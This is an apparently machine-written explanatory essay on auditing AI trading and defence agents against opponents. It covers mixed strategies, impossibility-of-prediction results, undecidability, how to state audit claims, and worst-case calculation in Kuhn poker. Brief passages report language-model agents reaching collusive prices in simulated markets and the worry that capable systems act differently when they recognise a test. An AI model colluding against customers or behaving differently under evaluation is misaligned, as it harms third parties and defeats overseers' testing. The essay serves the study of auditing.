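# Predicting and auditing AI agents before they are deployed against opponents

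## Background: agents, opponents and three kinds of prediction

An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions for someone without asking for approval each time. Many agents face opponents when they bid, bargain, play games or guard computer networks. An opponent is a person or another system whose interests wholly or partly conflict with the agent's and who can respond to what the agent does. An audit before deployment is meant to establish how the agent will behave against opponents while its owner can still hold it back. Most of the theory comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The evidence comes from game-playing programs and, more recently, from experiments with language models.

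Companies already use such agents in purchasing. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate low-value contracts with thousands of suppliers, as Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), agents now close deals in large numbers, and companies are still deciding how much authority to give them.

Suppose a firm's agent is negotiating to buy one widget from a seller's agent. The widget is worth 90 to the firm and costs the seller 40 to make. (These figures come from the players' instructions in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an experiment with negotiating agents.) Any price between 40 and 90 leaves both sides better off than no sale, so the agents are bargaining over how to split a gain of 50. Each side knows only its own figure, so neither knows the size of that gain.

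Before the firm switches the agent on, it can know that the agent will never pay more than 90, provided ordinary code outside the model blocks any deal above that price. It can't know the final price, which depends on a seller it may never have met. Most of what an auditor would like to find out falls between these two in predictability: how the agent opens, how fast it gives way, and whether a seller who has dealt with it before can push the price up.

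The choice of agent alone can change a price substantially. In December 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let agents trade real belongings on behalf of 69 employees without anyone approving the deals. It ran four versions of the market in parallel. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the same buyer bought the same broken folding bike from the same seller for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5 represented the seller, and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Participants with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

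### Players, payoffs and strategies

In game theory, the buyer and the seller are called players. Each outcome has a payoff for each player, a number for how good the outcome is for that player. At a price of 60, the buyer's payoff is 30 and the seller's is 20. If the talks fail, both get 0. The seller's cost is hidden information, a fact that affects the outcome and that only one side knows.

A strategy is a complete rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation the player can distinguish. A simple example is "Offer 50, add 5 after every refusal, stop at 80." The buyer's agent cannot distinguish a seller whose cost is 70 from one whose cost is 40 but who pretends it is 70, so its strategy must treat them alike until they act differently. A strategy that leaves some choices to chance is called a mixed strategy.

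If the seller learns the buyer's rule, it earns the most by refusing every offer below 80, which leaves the buyer with 10 of the 50. This is the seller's best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against a given fixed strategy. Two strategies form an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

Poker between two people is a zero-sum game, because whatever one wins, the other loses. The widget sale is general-sum, because the two sides want different prices but both lose if they fail to agree. This mixture of conflict and common interest makes auditing harder.

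### Matching pennies

The smallest game in which an agent needs a mixed strategy is matching pennies. The agent and its opponent each choose heads or tails at the same moment. If the coins match, the agent wins 1 from the opponent; if they differ, it pays 1. Let the agent play heads with probability *p* and the opponent with probability *q*. The chance of a match is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and subtracting the chance of a mismatch gives the agent's average payoff per round:

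(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

At *p* = 0.5 the first bracket is zero, so the average is zero whatever the opponent does. At *p* = 0.6 the average is 0.2 × (2*q* − 1). An opponent who notices the bias plays tails every time, winning 60 rounds in 100 and losing 40, for a gain of 0.2 a round, or 200 over a thousand rounds.

| Agent's chance of heads | Against constant heads | Against a fair coin | Against constant tails |
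|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 100% | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The guaranteed value of a game is the highest average payoff a player can secure whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies it is 0, and only the 50/50 strategy secures it. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, state the central theorem for two-player zero-sum games as a guarantee that a player can secure a certain average payoff even if the opponent knows the player's strategy. This form suits an auditor because the guarantee holds even if the opponent has read the agent's code, as long as the result of the coin toss stays secret.

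Exploitability is how far a strategy falls below the guaranteed value when it meets a best response. For matching pennies it is the size of 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for the fair coin and 0.2 for the 60/40 agent. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, write the same quantity from the opponent's side, as

ε(σ) = *v*(BR(σ), σ) − *v*\*

where σ is the agent's strategy, BR(σ) the opponent's best response to it, *v* the opponent's average payoff and *v*\* what the opponent would earn at equilibrium. In a zero-sum game the two versions give one number, since the opponent's extra gain is the agent's extra loss. In larger games finding the best response takes real computation.

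Playing safely in this way can mean earning less against a predictable opponent. Against an opponent who plays heads 70 percent of the time, the fair coin earns nothing on average, while an agent that always plays heads earns 0.4 a round but risks losing 1 a round if the opponent changes. Caen and colleagues trained a poker program to depart from equilibrium play in this way in Leduc Hold'em, a six-card version of the game. Against the weakest of their test opponents, it earned 0.82 big blinds (poker's usual unit of stake) a hand more than the equilibrium strategy did, and against an opponent playing the equilibrium, it did about 0.05 worse.

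### Three things one might predict

"Can we predict the agent?" is really three questions, and matching pennies shows how far apart the answers can lie.

One kind of prediction concerns the agent's next action. If the agent chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, an auditor with its full source code would still guess right only half the time. This randomness is useful because if testers could guess the agent's next move, opponents could too, and the agent would lose money.

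An auditor might instead want to know the probability of each action. For the fair coin, these probabilities are known exactly, and the auditor can use them to compute what any given opponent would earn.

One might also want to predict the range of payoffs the owner could end up with. Over 100 rounds, the fair coin's total lands between −20 and +20 about 96 percent of the time against any opponent. The 60/40 agent's average total over 100 rounds could be anything from −20 to +20 depending on the opponent, and chance adds further variation. So an auditor can know an agent's probabilities perfectly and still be unable to forecast its results. Conversely, the price cap of 90 limits what the purchasing agent can lose on a widget even if nobody understands how the model chooses its offers.

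The probabilities have to cover every situation the agent can distinguish, including situations that differ only in the agent's own past moves. An agent that strictly alternates heads and tails plays each half the time, but it loses every round to an opponent who spots the pattern.

Language models do something close to this. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models to make ten choices in a row between two letters with stated probabilities, showing them their earlier choices. At 50/50, five of the six chose each letter about half the time overall, but they switched letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive choices. The task had no opponent, but in matching pennies an opponent who always bet on a switch would gain at least 0.6 a round against these five models.

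Without a record of past choices, the models barely mixed. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, had found that models told to answer "1" with probability 49 percent answered "0" nearly every time, and Foster found much the same in newer models at unequal odds. Access to a random number generator cut the average error from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. Opponents could still exploit most of the models in an actual game, because the models had to work out the right probabilities themselves and some didn't use the generator. Foster tested this by splitting each model's choices in two, using one half to pick the opponent's best reply and the other to score it. Against four of the six models, the opponent still earned 4 to 14 percent more than the equilibrium payoff.

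### Where interests only partly conflict

The game in that experiment is a lopsided, non-zero-sum form of matching pennies, in which Row wants to match and Column wants to differ. In one version, Row earns 8 for matching on Top and Left, 2 for matching on Bottom and Right, and 1 otherwise. Column earns 2 for a mismatch and 1 for a match. At equilibrium, Row plays Top only half the time, because Row's probabilities have to keep Column indifferent between Left and Right, and Column's payoffs don't depend on the 8 as they would in a zero-sum game. When the models reasoned before answering, they played Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of cases, much as human subjects had in an earlier experiment. A Column player who always chose Right against them would earn nearly 2 a round, compared with 1.5 at equilibrium.

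Making the agent play its equilibrium strategy would not have guaranteed its equilibrium payoff. Row's half-and-half equilibrium strategy earns 1.875 on average at equilibrium, but Column can switch to always playing Right without lowering its own payoff, and Row then gets only 1.5. To secure 1.875 against every opponent, Row has to play Top one time in eight. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategy and the guaranteeing strategy would be the same. The lecture notes *Game Theory (Part 15)* similarly warn that the standard method of finding an equilibrium by planning for the worst works for two-player zero-sum games but fails for most others.

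Exploitability is even less adequate as a measure in bargaining. The widget buyer's guaranteed value is 0, since the seller can always walk away. An agent that refuses every offer gets 0, and so does an agent that accepts any price up to 90, because a seller who knows this will charge 90. Both agents have an exploitability of zero, but no firm would want either. The worst case is worth knowing for a trading agent, but an audit has to measure more than that.

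### Why a fixed test set is not enough

An ordinary software test feeds the program a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. Question-answering benchmarks for language models work the same way, and the score is the share of right answers. When an agent faces an opponent, the tester no longer controls all of the agent's inputs, and the right action can depend on what the opponent does.

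A single move, such as playing heads, is often neither correct nor incorrect by itself. The auditor cares about a property of many moves together. Yang and Zhang suspect that models mix their moves so badly partly because training against benchmarks with checkable answers rewards them for settling on one output, but they did not test this directly.

The larger difficulty is that an opponent can choose the agent's inputs after deployment. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual reasoning from tests. In its example, a tester starts with even odds that a coding assistant is malicious and assumes that a malicious one would write insecure code on 1 percent of tasks, independently each time. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that it is malicious fall below 1 in 20,000. The paper objects that a capable system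 might behave differently when it recognises a test. An opponent undermines the same calculation even if the agent does not change its behaviour when tested. The 1 percent is an average over the tester's inputs, and a seller who finds the one message in a hundred that makes a purchasing agent overpay will send that message every time.

An agent's score against an opponent also depends on the opponent. In Anthropic's market, the average price was $18.63 when Opus agents dealt with each other and $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, so neither figure measures Opus's selling performance in general.

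### The audit and the auditor's access

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims. They distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures a system's properties. They propose that independent third parties audit the companies that develop the most capable models. The firm that deploys a purchasing agent may well test it in-house, but they argue that an audit of a system built on a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. They also want auditors to state explicitly the conditions under which their findings hold, because a change to the model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

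How much an auditor can find out depends on their access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word or word-piece, and may let the auditor train the model further on their own data. White-box access is full access, which lets the auditor read and alter the model's internal states, although its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) may stay on the developer's servers. External evaluators have mostly had black-box access, often for days rather than weeks.

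The difference matters in practice when an auditor suspects that an agent plays 60/40. Estimates from behaviour alone improve slowly as replies accumulate. Foster collected 120 replies from each commercial model on a single decision, which leaves a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. With grey-box access, the auditor can read the probability directly if the model answers with a single word. If the model reasons first, the reasoning has usually settled the choice before the last word, so that word's probability reveals little about how often a fresh run would go the other way. None of the three depths of access reveals the opponent's strategy, which the auditor has to assume or put bounds on.

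## Choosing a claim that can hold against unknown opponents

An agent's results depend on its opponents, so an auditor who wants to say anything about those results has to account for them. One way is to study how sellers behave, predict how they will respond to the agent, and estimate the likely price from that. Economists proved some 25 years ago that this kind of forecast can fail even when every player is perfectly rational and sees every move, which is a good reason to look for claims that don't depend on one.

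### The ice-cream game

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young replace the money in matching pennies with treats. Players A and B each show heads or tails once a day. A wants the coins to match, B wants them to differ, and the loser buys the winner a treat that depends on the coins. A gets an ice-cream cone for two heads and a milkshake for two tails. B gets a coke if A shows heads and B shows tails, and a bag of chips if A shows tails and B shows heads. Each player knows how much they like each treat and how much they mind paying for one, but doesn't know the other's tastes.

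Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, ending on heads. A predicts tails for day eleven and plays tails to match. But if B is also good at predicting, B expects tails from A and plays heads to avoid a match. A's forecast was reasonable, but acting on it made it wrong. Any forecast confident enough to settle a player's choice has this problem, because the other player can then foresee the choice. In each of the four combinations of coins, one player would rather have played the other side.

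Both players can therefore predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random and the other knows the probabilities. A rational player does this only when heads and tails look exactly equally good, since the slightest edge is a reason to take the better one every time. In Foster and Young's example, B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if

0.127 × *u*(buy cone) + 0.873 × *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 × *u*(drink coke) + 0.873 × *u*(buy shake)

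where *u* is B's utility, or payoff, from each outcome. The left side is what B expects from heads and the right side what B expects from tails.

There is no reason for the two sides to be equal, because B's tastes date from before the game, while the 0.127 comes from B's initial beliefs and the moves so far. The forecast also can't adjust to B's tastes, because A doesn't know them and so can't act on them. Suppose the four utilities, in the order of the equation, are −1.03, 0.98, 1.01 and −0.96. B is then indifferent only if the chance of heads is 194/398, or about 0.487. Ten days of play can go about a million different ways (4 to the power of 10), so B's beliefs can produce at most about a million different forecasts for day eleven. If B's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that they exactly fit one of these forecasts is zero, however many days one adds.

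This proves the result for players who care only about today. Patient players might follow long conditional plans, so the proof for them is less direct. Suppose both forecast well over a long stretch. Each could average almost zero by tossing a fair coin every day, whatever the other did, so neither will accept much less. Neither can expect much more either, because what one wins the other roughly loses. If A leaned heavily towards heads on some day, B would foresee it and gain more than this narrow margin allows. Both must therefore randomize day after day, which requires them to be exactly indifferent between, say, a long run of heads and an equally long run of tails. Again, this happens only for tastes that have probability zero.

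The theorem covers finite two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the actions. Small random amounts, drawn before play begins, shift the payoffs, and each player knows only their own shifts. The players are perfectly rational, value future payoffs less than present ones, and learn only from the actions they observe. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not shrink to zero. Play does not come close to equilibrium either. The result is strong because it holds for every learning rule and every set of initial beliefs. In their working paper, Foster and Young claim that forecasts are bad in almost every period. The published version, *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), claims only that they are bad "a positive fraction of the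 time".

### A grain of truth

An earlier paper, Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), had suggested the opposite. It considers players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by Bayes's rule, giving more weight to the strategies that better predicted the observed moves. If the beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give the opponent's actual strategy any probability above zero, the players' forecasts become accurate in the long run and their play approaches equilibrium.

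The grain can be tiny. Suppose a player is almost sure that the opponent tosses a fair coin and assigns a probability of one in a million to the opponent's true strategy, "always tails". Each tails doubles the odds in favour of the true strategy. After 20 rounds the two hypotheses are about equally likely, and after 30 the true one is roughly a thousand times more likely.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, objected that rational players have trouble meeting the grain-of-truth condition. Suppose that in matching pennies each player believes the other follows one of three strategies: a fair coin, always heads, or always tails. The best response to these beliefs is to watch the opponent's first move and then switch for good to whatever beats it. This strategy isn't one of the three, and both players reason the same way, so each ends up using a strategy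 that the other had ruled out. From the second round on, both repeat the same move forever, and one player loses every time. The loser has seen the opponent play both heads and tails, concludes that the opponent must be using the fair coin, and sees no point in changing.

Adding more strategies to the list doesn't help, as long as they are added even-handedly and no equilibrium is built into the beliefs from the start, because the best response to a richer list is more complicated and again falls outside it. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) concluded that in many repeated games each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not occur. Testing an agent against a list of typical opponents has much the same problem, because an opponent who optimises against the agent need not be on the list.

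In a footnote, Nachbar also gives a short argument that needs almost no game theory. Suppose a rule forecasts the probability of an opponent's next move from the moves so far. An opponent can always play left when the rule gives left a probability of one half or less, and always play right otherwise. The rule's forecast will then be off by at least one half in every round. This applies to an auditor's forecasting model as much as to a player's, if an opponent can work out what the model predicts.

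Later work has found ways around parts of this problem. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every possible kind of play, and that this is feasible in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where the players want to match each other. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) builds on Norman's result to prove that language-model agents can reach equilibrium in repeated games. The proof depends on assuming the grain of truth and excluding a class of adversarial games in which Norman found that the conflict persists.

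*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the most ambitious answer. It constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the class. The construction uses a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Foster and Young's argument fails here because arbitrary real numbers can't shift the payoffs and because the oracle has enough freedom to make two actions exactly equal in value. The strategies are computable only in the limit, which means a program can produce better and better approximations, but nobody can tell how good the current one is. The result therefore solves a long-standing theoretical problem but is of very little use to an auditor with a deadline.

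### What an auditor can still predict

Foster and Young's theorem applies only to players who have to predict each other, and they note that the players' average behaviour may still look regular to an observer. In a learning method called fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent will keep choosing each action as often as in the past, and plays the best response. In matching pennies, the long-run share of heads then settles at one half, even though neither player chooses at random. Nachbar adds that in other games the moves can follow cycles that the players never notice but an outside analyst would spot at once, and an auditor with records of play could do the same.

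The players in the theorem also learn from actions alone. An auditor may be able to read the agent's code, inspect its probabilities, or run it repeatedly from the same starting point, and the theorem does not rule out learning the agent's complete strategy in these ways.

Real opponents are also not perfectly rational. The proof assumes that players always take the better action, however small its advantage. The theorem doesn't cover a seller who randomizes when two offers look about equally good, and presumably it doesn't cover any language model now on the market. Forecasts of real opponents may work quite well for a while.

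Still, the auditor of a trading agent has to say something about the opponents, whose code nobody will hand over. The auditor's forecast doesn't affect them while it goes unused. Once the firm tunes its agent to the forecast and releases the agent, sellers see its moves and can respond to them, which creates the same loop as in the ice-cream game.

### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

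An auditor who tries to compute what players could achieve at best, instead of forecasting what they will do, faces a different obstacle. Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, studied questions of the form "can this team of players make sure that something bad never happens, whatever the others do?" They proved that if some information is hidden from the players and they remember everything they have seen, this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every such question correctly.

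The proof turns a Turing machine into a game. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer with a head that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing symbols. No algorithm can tell for every such machine whether it will ever stop. In Dima and Ţiplea's game, Players 1 and 2 are a team that must keep the game out of an error state forever. Player 3 only picks branches at certain points, and each branch follows the history of one cell of the tape, or of a separator between two cells. The team's strategy has to work for every branch Player 3 might pick, so in effect it has to encode the contents of the whole tape at every moment.

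Hidden information keeps neighbouring cells consistent. Player 1 can't distinguish the branch for a cell from the branch for the separator on its right, and player 2 can't distinguish that separator's branch from the branch for the next cell. Suppose the head is on cell 2 and should move right. In the branch for cell 2, player 1 has to announce the move to avoid the error state. Player 1 can't distinguish this branch from the separator's, so player 1 also announces the move there, which forces player 2 to repeat it one step later. Player 2 can't distinguish the separator's branch from the branch for cell 3, so player 2 makes the same announcement there, and the game records that the head has arrived. The team can avoid the error state only by simulating the machine faithfully. If the machine stops, no legal announcement remains and the game enters the error state. The team can therefore win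 exactly when the machine runs forever, so an algorithm that could always determine who wins could also determine which machines stop.

This result limits audits less than it might seem to, because the proof needs a team of at least two players who see different things and can't pool what they see. A lone purchasing agent isn't such a team, but two sellers with different information who act together against the agent could be. Player 3 does so little in the proof that a fixed agent tossing coins could replace it. Determining what two such sellers can be certain of achieving, even against a known agent, can therefore be too hard in general.

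*Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2017) lists the cases in which an algorithm exists. One exists if the players have no memory or a bounded amount, or if all members of the team have the same information. One also exists under hierarchical observation, where the players can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as everyone below, and the ranking may change during play. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) relies on the same condition to make its verification problem solvable. However, the running time for hierarchical games is "nonelementary", which means that it outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2^(2^n) for a game of size n.

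Limiting players' memory doesn't make the problem easy either. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines systems whose short descriptions stand for exponentially many states, as a page of rules can stand for a very large game. It shows that even for memoryless players, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the description.

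Any game with finitely many moves and a fixed last round is also decidable, because one can in principle list every way it could go. Examples include a poker hand and a negotiation that ends after ten offers in whole dollars.

A single opponent facing a fixed agent has a planning problem. It must find moves that lead to a good result, but it sees only the agent's replies and not its internal state. If there is no limit on the number of moves, this problem is undecidable too. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves this for a broad class of problems in which a planner has only probabilistic information about the state and no fixed end date. According to the survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), this holds even if the planner receives no observations. For example, no algorithm can determine for every possible purchasing agent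 whether some series of messages, of any length, makes it overpay with a probability above 80 percent.

The auditor can avoid this problem in two practical ways. One is to limit the length of the interaction, say to 50 messages, and have the software enforce the limit after release. The other, if later payoffs count for less, is to accept an approximate answer. If each round counts 1 percent less than the one before, everything after round 1,000 makes up less than 0.01 percent of the possible total, so the auditor can ignore it and still know how large the error could be. Whether an exact threshold is crossed may remain undecidable, but few firms will need that much precision.

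### Promises that need no forecast

The strongest promise about results comes from the guaranteed value of a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose a defence agent can guard one of two servers each day while an attacker picks one to attack. The agent loses 3 if the attacker hits server X unguarded, 1 if the attacker hits server Y unguarded, and nothing if the attacked server is guarded. If the agent guards X with probability *p*, its average loss is 3(1 − *p*) from an attack on X and *p* from an attack on Y. At *p* = 0.75 both are 0.75, so the agent loses an average of 0.75 a day whichever server the attacker picks.

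The defender cannot guarantee an expected loss below 0.75. If the attacker goes for X a quarter of the time and Y otherwise, the defender's expected loss is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 when guarding X and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 when guarding Y. The minimax theorem generalizes this example to every finite two-player zero-sum game. The highest expected payoff that one side can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other side can hold it.

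The promise holds even if the opponent learns, because the agent makes a fresh random choice every day and the average of 0.75 still applies however the previous days went. By a standard inequality for sums of bounded random amounts, the agent's average loss over 10,000 days stays below 0.80 with a probability of at least 99 percent. The auditor has to check that the game is the right one, that the random numbers are good, and that the attacker can't see them in advance. Foster and Young's proof uses a guarantee of this kind, in which players who can't predict each other still limit their losses by falling back on the fair coin.

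An agent that doesn't know the payoffs in advance can get something weaker from a learning rule with a regret bound. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned with the best single action in hindsight. One standard rule gives each action a weight, starts them all at 1, and chooses actions with probabilities in proportion to their weights. After each round it multiplies each weight by *e* to the power of η times what that action would have earned, where η is a small step size. The bound follows from watching the total weight:

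1. The total is at least as large as the weight of the best action, so its logarithm ends at η × (best action's total) or more.
2. It starts at ln *N* for *N* actions. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, each round adds at most η × (the agent's average payoff that round) + η²/8.
3. Putting the two together, the expected total regret over *T* rounds is at most (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8.

The best step size makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of √(*T* ln *N* / 2). For two actions and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.024 and the bound is √(10,000 × 0.693 / 2), which is about 59 in total, or 0.006 per round.

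In matching pennies with a payoff of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, suppose the opponent plays heads 5,300 times in 10,000. Always playing heads would have earned 5,300, so the agent's expected total is at least 5,241, which is 59 less. Either always playing heads or always playing tails would earn at least 5,000 against any opponent, so no opponent can push the agent's expected total below 4,941. This holds even if the opponent adapts to everything the agent has done, provided it can't see the agent's next random choice. The rule needs to know what the other action would have earned, and a purchasing agent often doesn't know that. A standard variant works without this information, but its expected total can fall short of the better fixed action by up to about 167 over the same 10,000 rounds, instead of 59.

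An agent can also have low regret and still do badly. Regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, but a different agent would have provoked different moves. Suppose a buyer can pay promptly or late, and the supplier ships good parts only if the last payment was prompt. Prompt payment earns the buyer 0.6 with good parts and 0 with poor ones, while late payment earns 1 with good parts and 0.2 with poor ones. Late payment is better against either kind of shipment, so a buyer using the learning rule drifts towards it and ends up with poor parts, earning about 0.2 a round. That buyer's regret is close to zero, even though always paying promptly would have earned 0.6 a round. The regret bound applies to an agent known to be running the learning rule. Testing for regret from records of play belongs in audits after release.

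The simplest promise is a hard limit on the agent's actions rather than its payoffs, like the cap of 90 on the price of a widget. If the code that enforces the cap also stops the agent after 100 purchases a day, the agent won't spend more than 9,000 a day. This holds for any number of opponents, whatever they know and whether or not they work together, even if they have copied the model's weights. An auditor can verify the limit through ordinary software review, checking line by line that every payment passes through the check and that a seller can't get round it with a delivery fee, a second invoice or a price in another currency. The cap doesn't stop the agent from paying 89 for something the seller would have sold for 45.

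### Where payoff guarantees stop

A payoff guarantee covers only the outcomes included in the payoff. The defence agent's 0.75 a day, for example, measures only what happens to two servers. If the agent guards server X by blocking a range of addresses that a hospital also uses, the guarantee still holds, because the payoff doesn't include harm to the hospital.

An agent sometimes gets a good result for its owner by harming third parties. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* cites several experiments in which language-model agents in simulated markets reached collusive prices, or at least prices above the competitive level. Such prices give the owners of selling agents a payoff well above the guaranteed value, at their customers' expense. To cover third parties, the auditor has to measure the harm to them separately or set a hard limit that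 rules out the actions that cause it.

Guarantees also get weaker as more players join. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If all three toss fair coins, everyone averages 0. But if two of them secretly agree before each round on the same randomly chosen side, the third player differs from them half the time, whatever strategy it uses, and loses 1 a round on average. The guaranteed value has to allow for this, so it is −1 even when the other two don't coordinate. An auditor who wants to promise more than that has to assume something about whether the opponents coordinate, and should state that assumption in the claim.

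When the two sides share interests, the worst case is too pessimistic to be useful. The widget buyer's guaranteed value is 0 because the worst case includes a seller who would give up its own profit to hurt the buyer. A firm that plans for such a seller learns nothing about the prices it will pay. Claims about bargaining agents therefore have to be about particular kinds of opponents.

### Writing the claim

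A usable audit claim has to fix five things:

- **Measure:** what the auditor counts, such as average loss a day, price paid, or harm to outsiders.
- **Bound:** the number that the measure will not cross, and over what period.
- **Confidence:** how probable it is that the bound holds, or a statement that it holds with certainty.
- **Opponents covered:** who they are, how many, and whether they can coordinate.
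- **Access and budget:** what the opponents can see of the agent, and how many trials, how much computing power and how much money they can spend on finding a weakness.

For the defence agent, the claim could read: "With 99 percent confidence, the average loss over 10,000 days will stay below 0.80 a day against any attacker with any budget. The attacker may have read the code and seen every past choice, but cannot see the random numbers in advance." If the claim turns out to be false, we at least know which part to look at.

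The choice of opponents does most to determine what evidence the auditor needs.

| Opponents covered | A claim about the purchasing agent | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A named pool | The average price against these 12 seller programs, in these versions, is below 62 | Enough games against each of the 12 |
| A sampled population | Fewer than 1 in 100 of our current suppliers can get a price above 80 | A random sample of those suppliers |
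| Adaptive opponents with a stated budget | No seller with 1,000 practice negotiations and no view of the code can raise the average price above 75 | A serious search for such a seller, or a proof |
| All opponents | No purchase costs more than 90 | A hard limit or a mathematical guarantee |

A claim about a named pool of opponents is the easiest to test, but it goes out of date the fastest because it stops applying as soon as one of the 12 programs is updated. An opponent outside the pool may also play quite differently, as Nachbar's players did.

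A random sample lets the auditor make a claim about suppliers nobody tested. If 300 randomly chosen suppliers all fail to get more than 80, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the whole population could. (If the true share were 1 in 100, all 300 would fail only about 5 percent of the time.) The claim covers suppliers as they were on the day of the sample, and it no longer applies once they have dealt with the agent for a few months and shared what they learned.

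When opponents can adapt, the auditor has usually shown less than the claim states. If the auditor's own attackers, perhaps opponents trained for the purpose, used all 1,000 of their practice negotiations without getting the price above 75, the auditor knows only that those attackers failed. A cleverer attacker might succeed with the same number of practice negotiations. An accurate claim therefore names the attackers and the methods they used, unless a proof covers all other possible attackers.

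Several claims can apply to the same agent. The firm with the purchasing agent might accept a population claim for the price it expects to pay, check that claim against real invoices every month, and rely on the cap of 90 once suppliers have worked out how the agent behaves.

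## Calculating the worst case

An auditor can support a claim about every possible opponent by finding only the one who does best against the agent. If a computer can list every situation in the game, it can calculate how that opponent would play. The auditor needs the agent's complete strategy and holds it fixed. The agent then becomes part of the rules, like the shuffle of the cards, and the opponent faces a single-player planning problem.

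The calculation has four steps:

1. Write down the agent's probability for every action in every situation it can distinguish.
2. For each situation the opponent can distinguish, list the hidden states that fit it, such as the cards the agent might hold. Weight each state by the chance of that deal times the probability that the agent would have made the moves seen so far.
3. Take the opponent's last decisions first. Average each action's payoff over the hidden states, using the weights, and keep the best action.
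4. Go back one decision, use the values just found for everything that follows, and repeat until the start of the game.

The weights matter because the opponent must choose one action for all the states it can't tell apart. The opponent never needs to randomize, because at least one best response to a fixed strategy is deterministic.

### Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck is a king, a queen and a jack. Two players each put in 1 chip and get one card. The first player checks or bets 1 more chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player can check or bet. If the second player bets, the first player folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

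The second player earns an average of 1/18 of a chip a hand at equilibrium. Suppose the agent plays first and uses an equilibrium strategy. It always bets the king, bets the jack one time in three as a bluff, and always checks the queen. If it checks and the opponent bets, it folds the jack and calls with the queen two times in three.

Suppose an opponent holds the queen and faces a bet. The agent is equally likely to be dealt the king or the jack, but it always bets with the king and bets only a third of the time with the jack, so when it bets, it has the king three times in four. Calling earns an average of ¾ × (−2) + ¼ × 2 = −1, and folding also earns −1, so the opponent can't gain by changing how often it calls.

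If the agent stops bluffing and always checks the jack, it bets only with a king. An opponent with the queen should then fold to every bet, losing 1 instead of 2. An opponent with the king should bet after a check, because the agent calls two-thirds of the time with a queen. The opponent's other choices are obvious or make no difference. For example, if the opponent has the jack and the agent checks, the agent must have the queen, and the opponent loses 1 on average whether it checks or bluffs.

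The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which is to always bet or call with the king, to call a bet with the queen one time in three, and to bluff with the jack after a check one time in three. The table shows the opponent's average winnings in each of the six equally likely deals.

| Agent's card, opponent's card | With bluffs, against the equilibrium opponent | Without bluffs, against the equilibrium opponent | Without bluffs, against a best response |
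|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, queen | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Jack, king | 4/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Queen, jack | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Queen, king | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| King, jack | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| King, queen | −4/3 | −4/3 | −1 |
| Average | 1/18 | 1/18 | 1/9 |

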